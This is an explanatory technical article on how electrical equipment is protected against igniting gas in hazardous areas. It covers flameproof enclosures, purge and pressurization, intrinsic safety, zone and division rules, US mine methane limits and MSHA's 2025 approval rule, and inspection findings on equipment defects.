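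MSHA's Electrical Safety Division treats any rise of 2 psi per millisecond or more as pressure piling. At that rate, the pressure would take 30 milliseconds to reach 60 psi, so MSHA's criterion covers much slower rises than IEC's 5-millisecond criterion. If the pressure has stayed at or below 125 psi, the testers run at least six more explosions. Two are repeats, two have slightly more or less gas, and two have the spark in a slightly different place. If a peak exceeds 125 psi, the manufacturer has to change the design or show that the box can withstand twice the highest pressure.

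Motors are particularly prone to pressure piling because a narrow gap around the rotor connects the spaces at the two ends. IEC requires tests with ignition at each end in turn, both with the motor at rest and with it running at 90% or more of its top speed. In the US, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Tests to determine explosion-proof characteristics* (2010) also requires tests with the rotor still and turning.

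Designers can reduce the danger of pressure piling by leaving wide passages between compartments or by fully separating the compartments, each of which must then be flameproof on its own. The IEC tells them to avoid pressure piling as far as possible and, where they can't, to make the enclosure strong enough to withstand it.

### What the designer can ignore, and what has to be right

The starter's designer does not need to know which part will ignite the gas, or how often, whereas the level sensor's designer had to account for every capacitor and coil in the circuit. Contacts, a loose terminal and an overheated coil all lead to the same explosion. The designer can therefore use standard industrial equipment, which SIQ Ljubljana lists as the method's main advantage, with the heavy and expensive box as a drawback. The parts inside may even run hotter than the gas's ignition temperature. The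 starter's T4 marking limits only the temperature of the box's outer surfaces.

The layout of the parts matters because of pressure piling. An IEC certificate for a box that can hold different equipment has to specify which equipment may go inside and how that equipment is mounted. If a technician later adds a large relay, an explosion inside the box could produce a higher pressure than any the laboratory measured, even if the relay never sparks.

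The gas must be one the box was approved for, mixed with ordinary air at roughly normal pressure. Extra oxygen makes a flame hotter and harder to quench. IEC's 2026 general standard calls for further testing for equipment that will operate outside the normal range of pressure or oxygen.

The joint also has to stay as it was when it left the factory. IEC limits the average roughness of the joint surfaces to 6.3 micrometres and does not allow paint on them. Grease is acceptable if it does not harden with age. AEMT advises repairers not to lever covers off with sharp tools and to fit every bolt in the right grade and length. If a repair shop doubts that a box is still sound, a draft guide from IECEx (2012), IEC's certification system for this equipment, recommends repeating the overpressure test at 1.5 times the reference pressure.

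Corrosion, a deep scratch or a missing bolt can let flame through the joint, but the starter will still switch the pump as usual. Opening the cover also removes the protection completely, so the power has to be off first unless someone has confirmed that no gas is present.

The last assumption is that the event inside the box is a gas explosion, because that is what the approval tests reproduce. IEC excludes some other hazards, such as liquids that could break down and release oxygen, unless the box passes the tests with the resulting mixture. But a sustained electric arc or a failing lithium battery can release energy with or without gas in the box. When Dubaniewicz and colleagues published their study, MSHA had no procedure for testing the pressure from a battery failure.

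## How does pressurization keep gas out, and what happens when pressure is lost?

A small tube supplies the gas plant's analyser cabinet with clean air, which escapes through the door seal and cable entries. Gas would have to move against this flow to get in. The method works if the cabinet is free of gas when the power comes on and the air keeps flowing afterwards.

### From closed door to power on

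Before turning the cabinet on, a technician closes the door and starts the purge, and a control unit does the rest:

1. It sends a strong flow of air through the cabinet and out of a vent.
2. It measures the pressure in the cabinet and the flow at the vent, and times the purge.
3. Once enough air has passed through, it closes the purge valve, leaving a smaller flow to make up for leaks.
4. If the pressure is holding, it turns on the power.
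5. It keeps measuring the pressure and reacts if this falls below the minimum.

A gas detector is no substitute for the purge, and a draft of the next edition of IEC 60079-2, the IEC's pressurization standard, excludes using one to avoid purging from its scope. Where the hazard is dust, technicians vacuum the cabinet instead of purging it, because a strong flow of air would raise a dust cloud.

The overpressure is small. Pepperl+Fuchs' *Type of Protection "Purge and Pressurization"* gives minimums of 25 to 125 pascals (Pa), depending on the standard and the hazard. The US standard, the National Fire Protection Association's *Standard for Purged and Pressurized Enclosures for Electrical Equipment* (NFPA 496, 2024), sets a minimum of 25 Pa for gas, as does IEC's least demanding level. IEC's two stricter levels use 50 Pa.

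A pressure of 25 Pa, about one four-thousandth of atmospheric pressure, can push air out through a gap at about 6 metres per second, much faster than gas spreads through still air. But a wind of the same speed presses on the cabinet just as hard, so the margin is small.

During the purge, the pressure can be far higher. At 1,000 Pa, the air pushes on a door 0.9 m wide and 1.83 m tall with the weight of about 170 kg, too much for an ordinary single latch. Bottled gas is more dangerous because a failed regulator could let it in fast enough to burst the cabinet. A relief vent limits the pressure, and the IEC requires the cabinet to withstand 1.5 times its maximum overpressure without permanent deformation. If the vent opens into a hazardous area, it may also need a wire mesh to catch hot particles from a motor or switch.

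### How much air a purge needs

Suppose the cabinet is full of methane when the purge starts, and the incoming air mixes with the contents immediately. Each litre of air pushes out a litre of the mixture, which contains a little less methane than the litre before. After N cabinet volumes of air, the fraction of methane left is e^−N, where e is about 2.718.

| Volumes of air | Methane left | Condition of the mixture |
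|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | Too rich to explode |
| 1 | 37% | Too rich to explode |
| 2 | 13.5% | Explosive |
| 3 | 5.0% | At about the lower limit |
| 4 | 1.8% | Too lean to explode |
| 5 | 0.7% | Too lean to explode |

Turning on the power after two volumes would therefore be more dangerous than turning it on before the purge.

NFPA 496 requires purging with four enclosure volumes, and IEC accepts five for cabinets with simple interiors. Both bring methane well below its lower flammable limit, even if that limit is 4.4%, the figure in R. STAHL's manufacturer's handbook, *Essential Explosion Protection*. NFPA 69's margin is a quarter of the limit, which would take about 4.4 volumes to reach if the limit is 5%.

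Other gases leave less margin. R. STAHL gives propane a lower explosive limit of 1.7%, so a cabinet that started full of propane would still be just inside the explosive range after a purge of four cabinet volumes. A real cabinet would rarely fill completely with leaked gas, so the concentration would usually start lower. But the calculation also assumes perfect mixing, and imperfect mixing could leave pockets with more gas.

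If the analyser cabinet has the door described above and is 0.6 m deep, its volume is about 1 cubic metre, so five volumes are 5,000 litres. Pepperl+Fuchs gives typical purge flows of 570 to 1,130 litres per minute, so the purge would take between four and nine minutes. A compressed-air line sized for hand tools may not supply that flow.

### Dead corners

Air takes the easiest route from the inlet to the vent, so it can leave gas behind in corners, overfilled cable ducts or equipment with few openings. If one-twentieth of the cabinet stayed full of methane during a five-volume purge and that gas then spread, the average concentration would be 5.6% instead of 0.7%. Purging for longer might hardly help, because the extra air would follow the same route.

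The density of the gas also matters, because methane is lighter than air and tends to collect at the top, while propane is heavier and sinks. Testers therefore determine the purge time for cabinets with complicated interiors by testing with one gas lighter than air and one heavier, and taking samples from inside.

Designers can add baffles or tubes to direct the air. An industrial PC, for example, usually needs extra holes in its case or its own air line. Both standards exempt spaces of up to 20 cubic centimetres, such as the inside of a relay, but the IEC standard limits their combined volume to 1% of the cabinet's. At that limit, spaces full of methane would raise the cabinet's average methane concentration by only about one percentage point.

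Motors are harder to purge. NFPA 496 requires purging them with ten enclosure volumes of protective gas instead of four, and the pressure has to stay at 25 Pa or more throughout, according to a notice to manufacturers, Intertek's *Standards Update Notice (SUN)* (2026). IEC requires a purge test. A motor's fan can also create a spot inside the housing where the pressure is lower than outside, letting gas in even when the pressure elsewhere is high enough.

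### Shutdown or alarm

How the controls must respond to a loss of pressure depends on the location and the equipment inside. IEC has three levels of pressurization, which correspond roughly to three US types. In the US system, Division 1 covers Zones 0 and 1, and Division 2 corresponds to Zone 2.

| IEC level | US type | Location | Equipment inside | Minimum response to lost pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
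| pxb | X | Zone 1 or Division 1 | Ordinary | Automatic shutdown |
| pyb | Y | Zone 1 or Division 1 | Suitable for Zone 2 or Division 2 | Alarm |
| pzc | Z | Zone 2 or Division 2 | Ordinary | Alarm |

The analyser cabinet is pxb, so it loses its protection when it loses pressure, as AEMT (2026) points out. With the other two levels, something else would also have to go wrong before an explosion could occur, because the equipment in a pyb cabinet does not ignite gas in normal operation and a pzc cabinet stands where gas is rarely present.

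According to British figures for the zones, the chance that gas is present at a random moment is at most about 0.1% in Zone 2 but can be as high as 11% in Zone 1. These chances apply when the air supply fails only if the failure and the gas leak are unrelated. A collision that damages both a gas pipe and an air line, for example, would cause both at once.

An alarm also works only if someone hears it and acts. The standards do not specify exactly how quickly they must act, so Pepperl+Fuchs recommends automatic systems where possible.

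Shutting down immediately can be more dangerous than leaving the power on, for example if the cabinet controls a cooling system. Since its 2021 edition, NFPA 496 has allowed a Type X enclosure to stay powered for a short period in such cases, if there are audible and visual alarms in a place that is always staffed. The same edition requires an alarm on any bypass of the pressurizing system, and requires a tool, a password or similar protection for activating the bypass.

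Several cabinets can share one air supply. If air flows through them in series, a sensor in the last cabinet can cover them all, because a loss of pressure in an earlier one also reduces the flow to the last. But the sensor can't show which cabinet has lost pressure, so all of them have to be treated as unprotected.

### What remains after the power is off

A shutdown stops new energy from entering the cabinet, but some parts may already be hot. The temperature class of a pxb cabinet applies to its outside, so components inside can exceed it. If a heater starts at 300 °C in 20 °C surroundings and the difference halves every seven minutes, the heater will take about nine minutes to cool to 135 °C, the T4 limit.

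Such a cabinet must carry a warning that gives the parts' cooling time, and a timed lock can keep the door closed for that long. If the air supply has failed, gas can still leak into the locked cabinet, but a backup supply can maintain the pressure while the parts cool. In its draft, IEC requires manufacturers to provide the backup supply with the equipment or make it a condition of use.

Capacitors can stay charged too. A 100-microfarad capacitor in a mains power supply might be charged to 325 V and hold 5.3 joules, more than 17,000 times methane's minimum ignition energy. With a 100,000-ohm resistor across it, the energy would take about 50 seconds to fall below that minimum.

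Batteries, even a computer's coin cell, are a longer-lasting problem because they stay live after the mains is disconnected. IEC has specific requirements for batteries in pressurized equipment, but Pepperl+Fuchs found none in NFPA 496 and advises designers to use the IEC rules.

Power can also enter through network, USB and signal cables, so the shutdown has to disconnect those too. The switches that disconnect the power must be safe in gas without the cabinet's pressure. In one of Pepperl+Fuchs' examples, the main power switch sits in its own flameproof enclosure, so the pressurized cabinet relies on containment to disconnect its power safely.

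### When the gas is already inside

The analyser has to take in some of the gas it measures, and overpressure doesn't protect against a leak from the sample pipe. The pressure sensor won't detect such a leak either, because escaping gas raises the pressure in the cabinet.

One solution is sample pipework that the standard accepts as infallible, which has to pass pressure and leak tests. Another is dilution, a continuous flow of air large enough to keep the gas from any leak below its lower flammable limit. If 1 litre of methane escapes per minute, 19 litres of air per minute will hold the mixture at 5%, and 79 litres will hold it at 1.25%. The designer therefore needs to know the largest possible leak. IEC's draft adds requirements for limiting the flow of the sample and for analysers that contain a flame.

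Dilution cannot protect the area right next to the leak, where the gas has not yet mixed with enough air, so designers have to keep ordinary electronics out of it. The draft calls this area the undiluted volume and restricts which equipment may go there.

For liquid samples, it is hard to predict how quickly a leak will evaporate, so the amount of air needed is also uncertain. Engineers instead use nitrogen, which lowers the oxygen level until a flame cannot spread. Anyone who opens a cabinet filled with nitrogen could suffocate, so the cabinet must carry a warning. The protective gas must be air, not nitrogen, for gases with an upper explosive limit above 80%, such as acetylene, which can decompose explosively without oxygen.

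The rules for a whole room of analysers can be less strict. According to Intertek, NFPA 496 does not require automatic shutdown if the room is classified as Division 1 or Zone 1, presumably because the equipment there must already be suitable for gas. It also waives the requirement in some cases where the expected release is limited or zero.

### How reliable the controls have to be

Engineers call the level sensor's resistor and the motor starter's box passive protection because they work without detecting anything. Pressurization is active because it needs a continuous supply of air, a sensor that detects when the supply fails, and a switch that then cuts the power.

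An advantage of active protection is that damage to the cabinet usually shows. If a door seal tears, the pressure falls and the power goes off, whereas a motor starter with a scratched flame path keeps working as usual. But the damage shows only if the sensor detects the drop in pressure.

For Type X, NFPA 496 requires the sensor to take its signal directly from the enclosure, with no valve in between. A sensor on the supply line could show normal pressure while the enclosure door was open, and a closed valve could trap pressure at the sensor. The trade publication Panel Builder US warns that a sensor too close to an internal fan can also give a false alarm or miss a real loss of pressure. Checking that a supply fan's motor is turning is not enough, because a mechanical failure can stop the airflow while the motor runs.

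The air also has to be clean. If the compressor's intake is in a hazardous area, it can pump gas into the cabinet at the right pressure, and no pressure sensor will detect the problem. The protective gas supply also needs power whether or not the cabinet has it, which NFPA (2021) called essential in a committee note. Otherwise, a shutdown could also stop the compressor, and nobody could purge the cabinet to restart it.

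IEC is changing its reliability requirements for these controls. The 2014 edition of its pressurization standard uses the term "single fault tolerant". The draft, which national committees voted on until March 2026, replaces this with "normal use and expected malfunctions" and specifies which pxb safety devices or control functions have to allow for such malfunctions. Neither phrase sets a maximum failure rate. The pyb and pzc levels allow a person to be part of the control loop, for example by timing the purge and turning on the power.

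Testing the controls more often greatly reduces the time a failure goes unnoticed. Suppose a pressure switch sticks once in 50 years on average and only a test reveals it. It would be stuck about 1% of the time with yearly tests and about 0.08% of the time with monthly tests. The draft requires manufacturers to explain how to check the controls and requires a check before the equipment goes into service.

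Pepperl+Fuchs says the biggest mistake people make with this method is believing that an approved control unit makes a cabinet safe by itself, when nobody may have checked whether the purge air reaches every part of the cabinet. *Properly applying NFPA 496 Pressurized Enclosures in a HAZLOC*, an article by the safety consultancy SAFTENG, calls NFPA 496 one of the most abused standards for hazardous locations. IEC's draft no longer lets manufacturers sell pressurized equipment without some of its safety devices and leave the buyer to add them, which was previously allowed if the certificate listed what was missing.

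## Where is each method allowed, and why?

Of the gas plant's three devices, only the level sensor is suitable for Zone 0, where gas is nearly always present, as in the space above the petrol in a vented storage tank. The motor starter and the analyser cabinet can be used in Zones 1 and 2.

The table below combines the levels in R. Stahl's *Marking of Electrical Equipment*, a manufacturer's chart, with the US rules for divisions.

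| Method | Zone 0 | Zone 1 | Zone 2 | Division 1 | Division 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic safety | ia | ia, ib | ia, ib, ic | If listed for it | If listed for it |
| Flameproof or explosion-proof enclosure | da (gas sensors only) | da, db | da, db, dc | Explosion-proof | Explosion-proof |
| Pressurized enclosure | None | pxb, pyb | pxb, pyb, pzc | Types X and Y | Types X, Y and Z |

Encapsulation has a level for each of the three zones. Increased safety has none for Zone 0.

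The US electrical code introduced divisions in 1931 and added zones as an alternative in 1996, according to EC&M's *Navigating the NEC's Requirements for Hazardous (Classified) Locations*. The American Industrial Hygiene Association's *Considerations for Hazardous Locations in General Industry* defines Division 1 as locations where the hazard is normally present and Division 2 as locations where it is present only under abnormal conditions. US workplace rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) permit explosion-proof equipment in both divisions. For construction sites, the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) permits intrinsically safe equipment in any hazardous location that the equipment's listing covers.

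Because Division 1 includes Zone 0, the two systems can allow different equipment in the same place. The division system lets an engineer put an explosion-proof box where gas is nearly always present, but the zone system does not. Where US employers use zones, their rules follow the international pattern. The Washington Administrative Code, for example, permits flameproof equipment in Zone 1, pressurized equipment in Zones 1 and 2, and intrinsically safe equipment in Zones 0 and 1.

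The boundaries between zones are less firm than they look in the table, because the hours per year assigned to each zone are only conventions. A pzc cabinet would be allowed in a spot with gas for 50 hours a year under the American figures but not under the British ones. The IEC also lets operators consider the consequences of an ignition when they choose a protection level, so an operator could ask for Gb equipment in a Zone 2 area next to a crowded workshop.

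Engineers are supposed to choose a type of protection late in the process. The 2013 edition of IEC's installation standard puts replacing the flammable material first, followed by reducing its quantity and preventing leaks. Engineers then classify whatever hazard remains. A sixth edition replaced this one in August 2024, but Thedens (2024), who chairs the responsible IEC committee, writes in *Edition 6 of IEC 60079-14 is here* that the content is nearly the same.

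### Why Zone 0 is different

An explosion in Zone 2 requires a leak and an equipment fault at the same time, and both are unlikely. In Zone 0 the gas is already there, so only the equipment prevents an explosion. Ga equipment therefore has to avoid igniting the gas even during rare malfunctions or two independent ones.

Level ia meets that requirement because assessors check the circuit with two counted faults. MSHA gives the same reason for level ia's acceptance in Zone 0. An ib circuit might ignite gas after a second fault.

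A flameproof starter could cause explosions in Zone 0 even without a fault. If the pump started and stopped five times a day, the starter's contacts would arc about 3,650 times a year. Not every arc would cause an explosion, because the box needs time to draw in fresh gas after each explosion, but there could still be hundreds a year. IEC's test for escaping flame usually involves only five explosions, and it was not meant to show that a box can withstand an explosion every day for years. The box is also the only barrier between the arc and the gas outside, so a single badly damaged joint could let the flame through.

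If a pressurized cabinet's air supply failed in Zone 0, the cabinet would almost certainly be surrounded by gas, whereas in Zone 1 there would be a good chance that no gas was nearby. The cabinet's controls would cut the power, but gas could leak in while some parts were still hot. If a pressure switch had stuck unnoticed, the power would stay on.

### The flameproof level for Zone 0

The table shows one exception for flameproof enclosures, level da. MSHA, citing the testing company Intertek, notes that it applies only to catalytic sensors in portable combustible gas detectors.

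These sensors work only if gas reaches their hot surface, so the gas can't be excluded. Limiting the electrical energy is not always enough either, as the case of hydrogen showed. The remaining method is to contain the flame, which is much easier in a chamber the size of a fingertip than in a motor starter, because the chamber holds little gas to burn and has a lot of metal around it.

Level da therefore shows that containment can be good enough for Zone 0 on a very small scale, but it can't be used to protect a motor there.

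### Combining two methods

Equipment can also reach the highest protection level, Ga, by combining two independent types of protection that are each good enough for Zone 1. A separate IEC standard for Ga equipment allows this.

If a designer puts an ib circuit in a db enclosure, both protections would have to fail to cause an explosion outside. The enclosure would contain the explosion if two faults made the circuit capable of igniting gas, and the circuit would still be unable to ignite the gas if someone scratched the enclosure's flame path.

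How much this helps depends on whether the two are independent. If each were defective 1% of the time, independently of the other, both would be defective 0.01% of the time. But a technician who fits the wrong part and then leaves out some cover bolts could defeat both in one visit, and the real figure would then be much closer to 1%.

The motor starter is hard to protect in this way. Its contacts carry too much power for intrinsic safety, and they arc in normal operation, which rules out increased safety. A designer could try to pressurize the flameproof box, but putting the starter outside the tank would be far simpler.

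### Gassy mines in the United States

IEC's installation standard does not cover the underground parts of coal mines, and US mines do not use zones. NIOSH describes a system with only two kinds of location. Coal miners dig parallel tunnels and connect them with passages called crosscuts. The rules treat the atmosphere as always potentially explosive beyond the last open crosscut, towards the coal face, and in several other specified areas. Electrical equipment elsewhere in the mine needs no explosion protection.

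The boundary depends only on the position in the mine, and nobody estimates how often gas will be present. A NIOSH table matches the area beyond the last crosscut with Zone 0, but NIOSH warns against inferring too much from this because the table compares the equipment the two systems allow, not how much gas is present.

In the hazardous areas of a mine, miners must use permissible equipment, which MSHA has traditionally approved in two forms, intrinsically safe and explosion-proof. Explosion-proof machines can therefore work where the rules always assume a potentially explosive atmosphere. This looks much more permissive than the rules for Zone 0, though the mine must also keep the methane concentration low and turn off most equipment when it rises.

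### Power off at 1% methane

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Actions for excessive methane*, when methane reaches 1.0% in a working place or its fresh air supply, miners must switch off all electrically powered equipment in the affected area except intrinsically safe atmospheric monitoring systems. They must also shut off other machinery, adjust the ventilation at once and do no other work there until the methane falls below 1.0%.

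At 1.5% methane, everyone must leave except people the Mine Act exempts, such as those needed to correct the problem. Someone must also disconnect the power at its source, except for intrinsically safe monitoring equipment.

Air with 1.0% methane cannot explode, because it has only a fifth of the methane it would need. But miners test the air at least 12 inches (30 cm) away from the roof, floor, face and side walls, and methane seeping out of the rock is more concentrated close to the rock. The concentration can also rise quickly, and an early shutdown allows for both problems.

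Miners must switch off an explosion-proof coal-cutting machine long before the air around it becomes explosive, even though its enclosures have passed tests in which methane exploded inside them. The enclosures provide protection when gas arrives before anyone detects it or cuts the power.

The rule only partly supports the conclusion that US regulators trust intrinsic safety and distrust explosion-proof enclosures. It exempts intrinsically safe devices only if they monitor the atmosphere. Monitoring has to continue because miners need to know when the air is safe again. The shutdown also applies to machinery with no electrical power, so it can't be only a judgement about electrical protection. A cutting machine can strike sparks from rock and release more methane from the coal, and leaving it on would not clear the gas.

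Even so, the exception requires the monitoring system to be intrinsically safe, so an explosion-proof one would have to be switched off. For equipment that has to keep running in gas, regulators chose the method that prevents ignition.

The limits are looser in return air, which carries methane away from the working section. At 1.0% methane the mine only has to adjust its ventilation, and the power goes off at 1.5%. Some mines can wait until 1.5% to adjust the ventilation if they have an airflow of at least 27,000 cubic feet per minute (about 13 cubic metres per second), continuous methane monitoring with an alarm, and a machine that keeps spreading rock dust while they produce coal. A mine can therefore qualify for a higher limit with better monitoring, but not with better enclosures on its machines.

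### The rule of January 2025

MSHA first proposed a more ambitious version of its rule on equipment approvals in November 2020. Under it, MSHA would have accepted 14 consensus standards, eight approved by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) and six published by IEC. After a 12-month transition, manufacturers would have had to use them wherever they applied. Several commenters, including NIOSH, objected that this was too fast and that small manufacturers might lack the resources to redesign their products.

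The final rule took effect on January 9, 2025. It accepts the eight ANSI standards, rejects the six from IEC, and lets manufacturers continue to use MSHA's own requirements, known as Part 18. The ANSI and IEC standards cover the same six subjects. There are eight ANSI standards because the two on intrinsic safety each appear in two versions.

MSHA had at first considered both sets safe enough. It changed its mind after an objection from UL Solutions, the testing company that publishes six of the eight ANSI standards and so had an interest in the outcome. UL made three points:

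- IEC lets manufacturers declare for themselves that they meet requirements on fire, electric shock and injury, while the US versions require a third party to check.
- IEC permits less robust wiring methods.
- IEC's certification system requires a quality audit only every 18 months. The US programme requires at least four factory visits a year.

MSHA agreed with all three and added that European wire sizes and circuit breakers do not match American ones, so a mine electrician could connect two approved components that are unsafe together.

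These objections are about checking, wiring and compatibility, not about how well a resistor limits current or a flame path cools gas. Several commenters supported the IEC standards. The National Mining Association pointed out that mines in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and South Africa use equipment evaluated under them, and the manufacturer Dräger knew of no incident caused by a gap in the proposed standards. Both had an interest in the outcome, and a manufacturer might not hear of every incident, but their evidence suggests that the protection itself works and that the problem is using IEC equipment in American mines without adapting it.

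The rule also accepts only the highest levels of protection in the ANSI standards, which are ia, da and ma (for encapsulation). Commenters wanted MSHA to accept lower levels too. The equipment maker Matrix Design Group argued that coal mines do not operate continuously in Zone 0 conditions and are more like Zone 1 or sometimes Zone 2. According to the German manufacturer Eickhoff, a typical intrinsically safe mining product is only ib and must be switched off when an explosive atmosphere arises. The highest levels are usually for equipment that has to keep working in gas, such as methane monitors and cap lamps.

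Dividing the equipment this way would be sensible, and US mines already switch most of it off at 1.0% methane. NIOSH suggested accepting the middle levels in mines with extra monitoring that cut the power automatically. MSHA replied that this would require changing its ventilation rules, which was outside the scope of the rulemaking. It also believed that the lower levels gave less protection than Part 18.

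The limit excludes almost all flameproof enclosures. Because da covers only gas sensors, a manufacturer cannot use the new route for a motor starter. The mining equipment maker Komatsu asked MSHA to accept db as well. It argued that the explosion-proof equipment MSHA already approves would not meet the Zone 0 criteria either, and that automatic shutdown at 2.0% methane keeps machines from running in Zone 0 conditions for long.

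Komatsu makes a strong argument by holding both kinds of enclosure to the same standard. MSHA did not dispute the point about Zone 0. It answered that db enclosures were beyond the scope of the rule, and cited its own 2006 comparison, which found that IEC flameproof equipment needed modification to match MSHA's requirements. Those requirements include limits on surface temperature and enclosure length, the latter presumably because an explosion can build up more pressure in a long enclosure.

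### Explosion-proof and flameproof

The disagreement about these boxes is older than the 2025 rule. In an earlier account, NIOSH explains that mining law requires supporters of a new consensus standard to show that it is as safe as the existing one, while regulators in other US industries adopt such a standard unless it is proven unsafe.

Showing that the IEC and MSHA criteria gave equivalent protection was hard even for intrinsic safety, where both sets grew out of the same 1988 document. NIOSH's first detailed comparison was inconclusive, largely because many of the IEC provisions were at least 40 years old and the reviewers did not know the reasons for them. Safety records suggested that both sets of criteria worked, but researchers needed further studies to conclude that they were equivalent.

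For enclosures, the differences were larger. A 2005 MSHA review found its own criteria significantly more conservative than IEC's on points that directly affect how an enclosure contains an explosion. NIOSH therefore thought the two sets of criteria could not readily be called equivalent. US industries that use divisions also have their own standard for explosion-proof enclosures, which is closer to MSHA's criteria than to IEC's, so the two names in the second row of the table are not interchangeable.

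A box can have a smaller safety margin than another and still be safe. If an IEC box already contains every explosion it is likely to face, a wider margin makes little practical difference. But that argument cannot satisfy a legal test of equivalence. In NIOSH's view, accepting flameproof boxes would require either a rule that "sufficient" protection is enough, or a way to measure protection and show that the difference is insignificant compared with the benefits.

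NIOSH asked whether other types of protection could make methane monitors with automatic shutoff cheaper and more practical. A mine with many such monitors might be safer overall, even if each one had slightly less protection than current rules require. Testing this would require assessing the whole system, including ventilation and maintenance, but MSHA approves equipment one product at a time.

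### Opening equipment with the power on

Technicians sometimes have to open equipment in a hazardous area to repair or adjust it, and the three methods differ in whether the power can stay on while they work.

Stopping the pump does not make the flameproof starter safe to open, because the incoming supply terminals are still live. The technician has to disconnect the supply further back and make sure nobody can reconnect it. If the work requires power, as fault-finding often does, someone has to keep checking for gas until the cover is back on, normally under a written permit.

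The analyser cabinet loses its overpressure when the door opens, so the same precautions apply. It also has to be purged again afterwards, so even a quick adjustment interrupts measurements for several minutes.

The level sensor can stay on while a technician disconnects its wires or measures the current, even in an explosive atmosphere. This is very useful for instruments that need regular calibration, and it removes the temptation to skip a tedious shutdown.

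The freedom has limits, because the designer's calculation covers only the energy in the original circuit. An ordinary multimeter contains a battery that could add energy, so technicians need a meter approved for the purpose. They also have to keep separate intrinsically safe circuits apart. IEC explains that each circuit is safe if its own wires touch, but that the assessment does not cover a short circuit between two independent circuits. Its 2013 edition therefore added requirements for terminal boxes that contain more than one circuit.

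If a slipped screwdriver connected the supply lines of two circuits that each use the 93 mA barrier described earlier, a spark could draw up to 186 mA from the two barriers together. That is slightly more than IEC's tables allow for hydrogen, even with no safety factor.

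## What do failure records show?

Explosion-protected equipment rusts, leaks and wears out like other equipment. HSE published *Inspection and maintenance of explosion protected (Ex) electrical equipment in hazardous areas* (2011), an information sheet for offshore operators in Britain, after several incidents in which light fittings in hazardous areas overheated, melted inside or exploded.

### Light fittings that made their own gas

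A small number of these explosions were violent, and HSE suspects that the gas came from inside the fittings rather than from a leak in the process plant. Sea water had got into them, and an electric current can release hydrogen from sea water (electrolysis). HSE's laboratory confirmed that this can happen, though it depends heavily on the shape of the parts and on the design of the ballast, which controls the lamp's current. Even a steady 0.1 A would produce about 0.4 litres of hydrogen in nine hours, enough to bring 10 litres of air to roughly 4% hydrogen if none escaped.

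Area classification assigns zones by how often gas leaks from the plant, so it can't predict an explosive mixture that forms inside a fitting without a leak. A fitting in Zone 2 could hold such a mixture for weeks. If it were a flameproof fitting built for propane, its joints might also be too wide to stop a hydrogen flame.

HSE does not say which type of protection the exploded fittings had. The protection worked if the fittings were flameproof and the flame stayed inside, but it failed if they were increased safety fittings, which are not built to contain an explosion.

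The overheating came instead from worn-out fluorescent tubes. A ballast without a cut-off keeps driving a worn-out tube, and the electrode can briefly reach 800 °C as it breaks, which is within the range of surface temperatures that can ignite methane. A hot piece of wire may then fall on the glass and melt a hole in it. Blackened ends, flickering and a reddish glow give some warning, but HSE says that frequent inspection does not remove all the risk. The alternatives it lists are replacing tubes in groups before they fail, fitting ballasts that switch off a worn-out tube, and changing to another kind of lamp.

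Some operators blamed tubes with two pins at each end, which they thought made poorer contact than tubes with one. The laboratory examined 48 two-pin contacts from fittings that had been used offshore and found no bad contacts, overheating or arcing. All 48 came from one installation, and even if they were independent, the true defect rate could be as high as about 6% at 95% confidence. Two other fittings had burnt out badly, but one had two-pin tubes and the other had one-pin tubes, so they did not support the operators' theory either. Water had entered one through a damaged cover, and the damage to the other made the original cause hard to determine.

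### Defects, ignitions and explosions

People use "failure" for a rusty joint, an explosion inside a light fitting and an explosion that wrecks a tank, but each is evidence of something different.

A defect found at inspection means the protection may be weaker than it should be, although nothing has ignited yet. An ignition inside equipment means gas reached an ignition source. That is a failure of intrinsic safety or pressurization, but a flameproof enclosure is built to contain it. An explosion that spreads means every layer of protection failed, or something other than the equipment ignited the gas.

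Defects can be common while explosions remain very rare. Suppose 5% of a plant's flameproof boxes have a joint that would let flame through, and gas explodes inside each box once in 10,000 years on average. Flame would then escape about once in 200,000 box-years, or once every 200 years in a plant with 1,000 boxes. These figures are invented, but they show why an operator's good record is weak evidence that the boxes are sound.

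### Which defects an inspector can see

The table lists typical defects for each method.

| Method | Often visible from outside | Usually found only by opening, testing or checking documents |
|---|---|---|
| Flameproof enclosure | Missing bolts, a cracked cover, an obviously wrong cable entry | Corroded, scratched or painted joint surfaces |
| Pressurized enclosure | A torn door seal, a failed air supply, low pressure on the gauge | A bypassed interlock, a stuck pressure switch, a blocked purge route |
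| Intrinsic safety | A crushed cable, a missing cable marking | The wrong barrier, poor separation in a junction box, a bad earth connection |

Inspectors distinguish three grades of inspection. A visual inspection uses only the eyes, a close inspection adds tools and a ladder where necessary, and a detailed inspection means opening the equipment. Missing bolts show up in a visual inspection, and loose bolts in a close one. A corroded flame path may show rust at its outer edge, but the inspector has to remove the cover to see how far the rust extends.

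Defects are hardest to notice in intrinsically safe circuits. A level sensor works normally even if its safety barrier has too low a resistance, so an inspector must compare the barrier's label with the documents for that circuit. Detecting a poor earth connection requires a measurement, because the earth carries no fault current until a fault occurs.

A survey limited to the outside of equipment will find more problems with flameproof boxes than with intrinsically safe circuits, even if both are in equally bad condition.

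### What inspections have found

Regulators have found many defects in offshore explosion-protected equipment. HSE's inspectors saw equipment in poor condition and doubted that some operators' maintenance procedures were working. *Hazardous Area Electrical Equipment* (2021), a safety alert from Australia's offshore petroleum regulator, NOPSA, reports that failures in selection, installation and maintenance led to numerous inspection recommendations. The regulator also issued improvement notices and some prohibition notices. Step Change in Safety, an offshore industry body, describes such notices as a response to defects that could pose an immediate threat to health and safety.

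None of this gives a defect rate, which would require knowing how many items inspectors examined as well as how many they found defective. It would also require a fair sample, and inspectors have good reason to concentrate on the equipment and sites that worry them.

The Energy Institute's *Investigation into the ignition risks due to the ageing effects* (2020) was more systematic. The testing company Intertek sent a questionnaire to member companies, visited a refinery, a gas plant and four coastal terminals, and tested equipment taken out of service. Some equipment in the industry is at least 30 or 40 years old. The main problems were corrosion, water getting in through poor seals, plastics damaged by sunlight or other conditions, and missing labels.

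A missing label matters too, because without it nobody can tell whether a flameproof box is suitable for hydrogen or only for propane. Some companies now engrave their own identification tags and keep the equipment's details in site records.

The study found little evidence that age by itself makes this equipment more likely to ignite gas. Some plastic enclosures that looked degraded still passed tests for impact and water entry, so poor appearance does not reliably indicate lost protection. The Energy Institute warns that these findings have limits. The samples were small, and Intertek could examine working equipment on site only from the outside, so it could not see most of a flame path.

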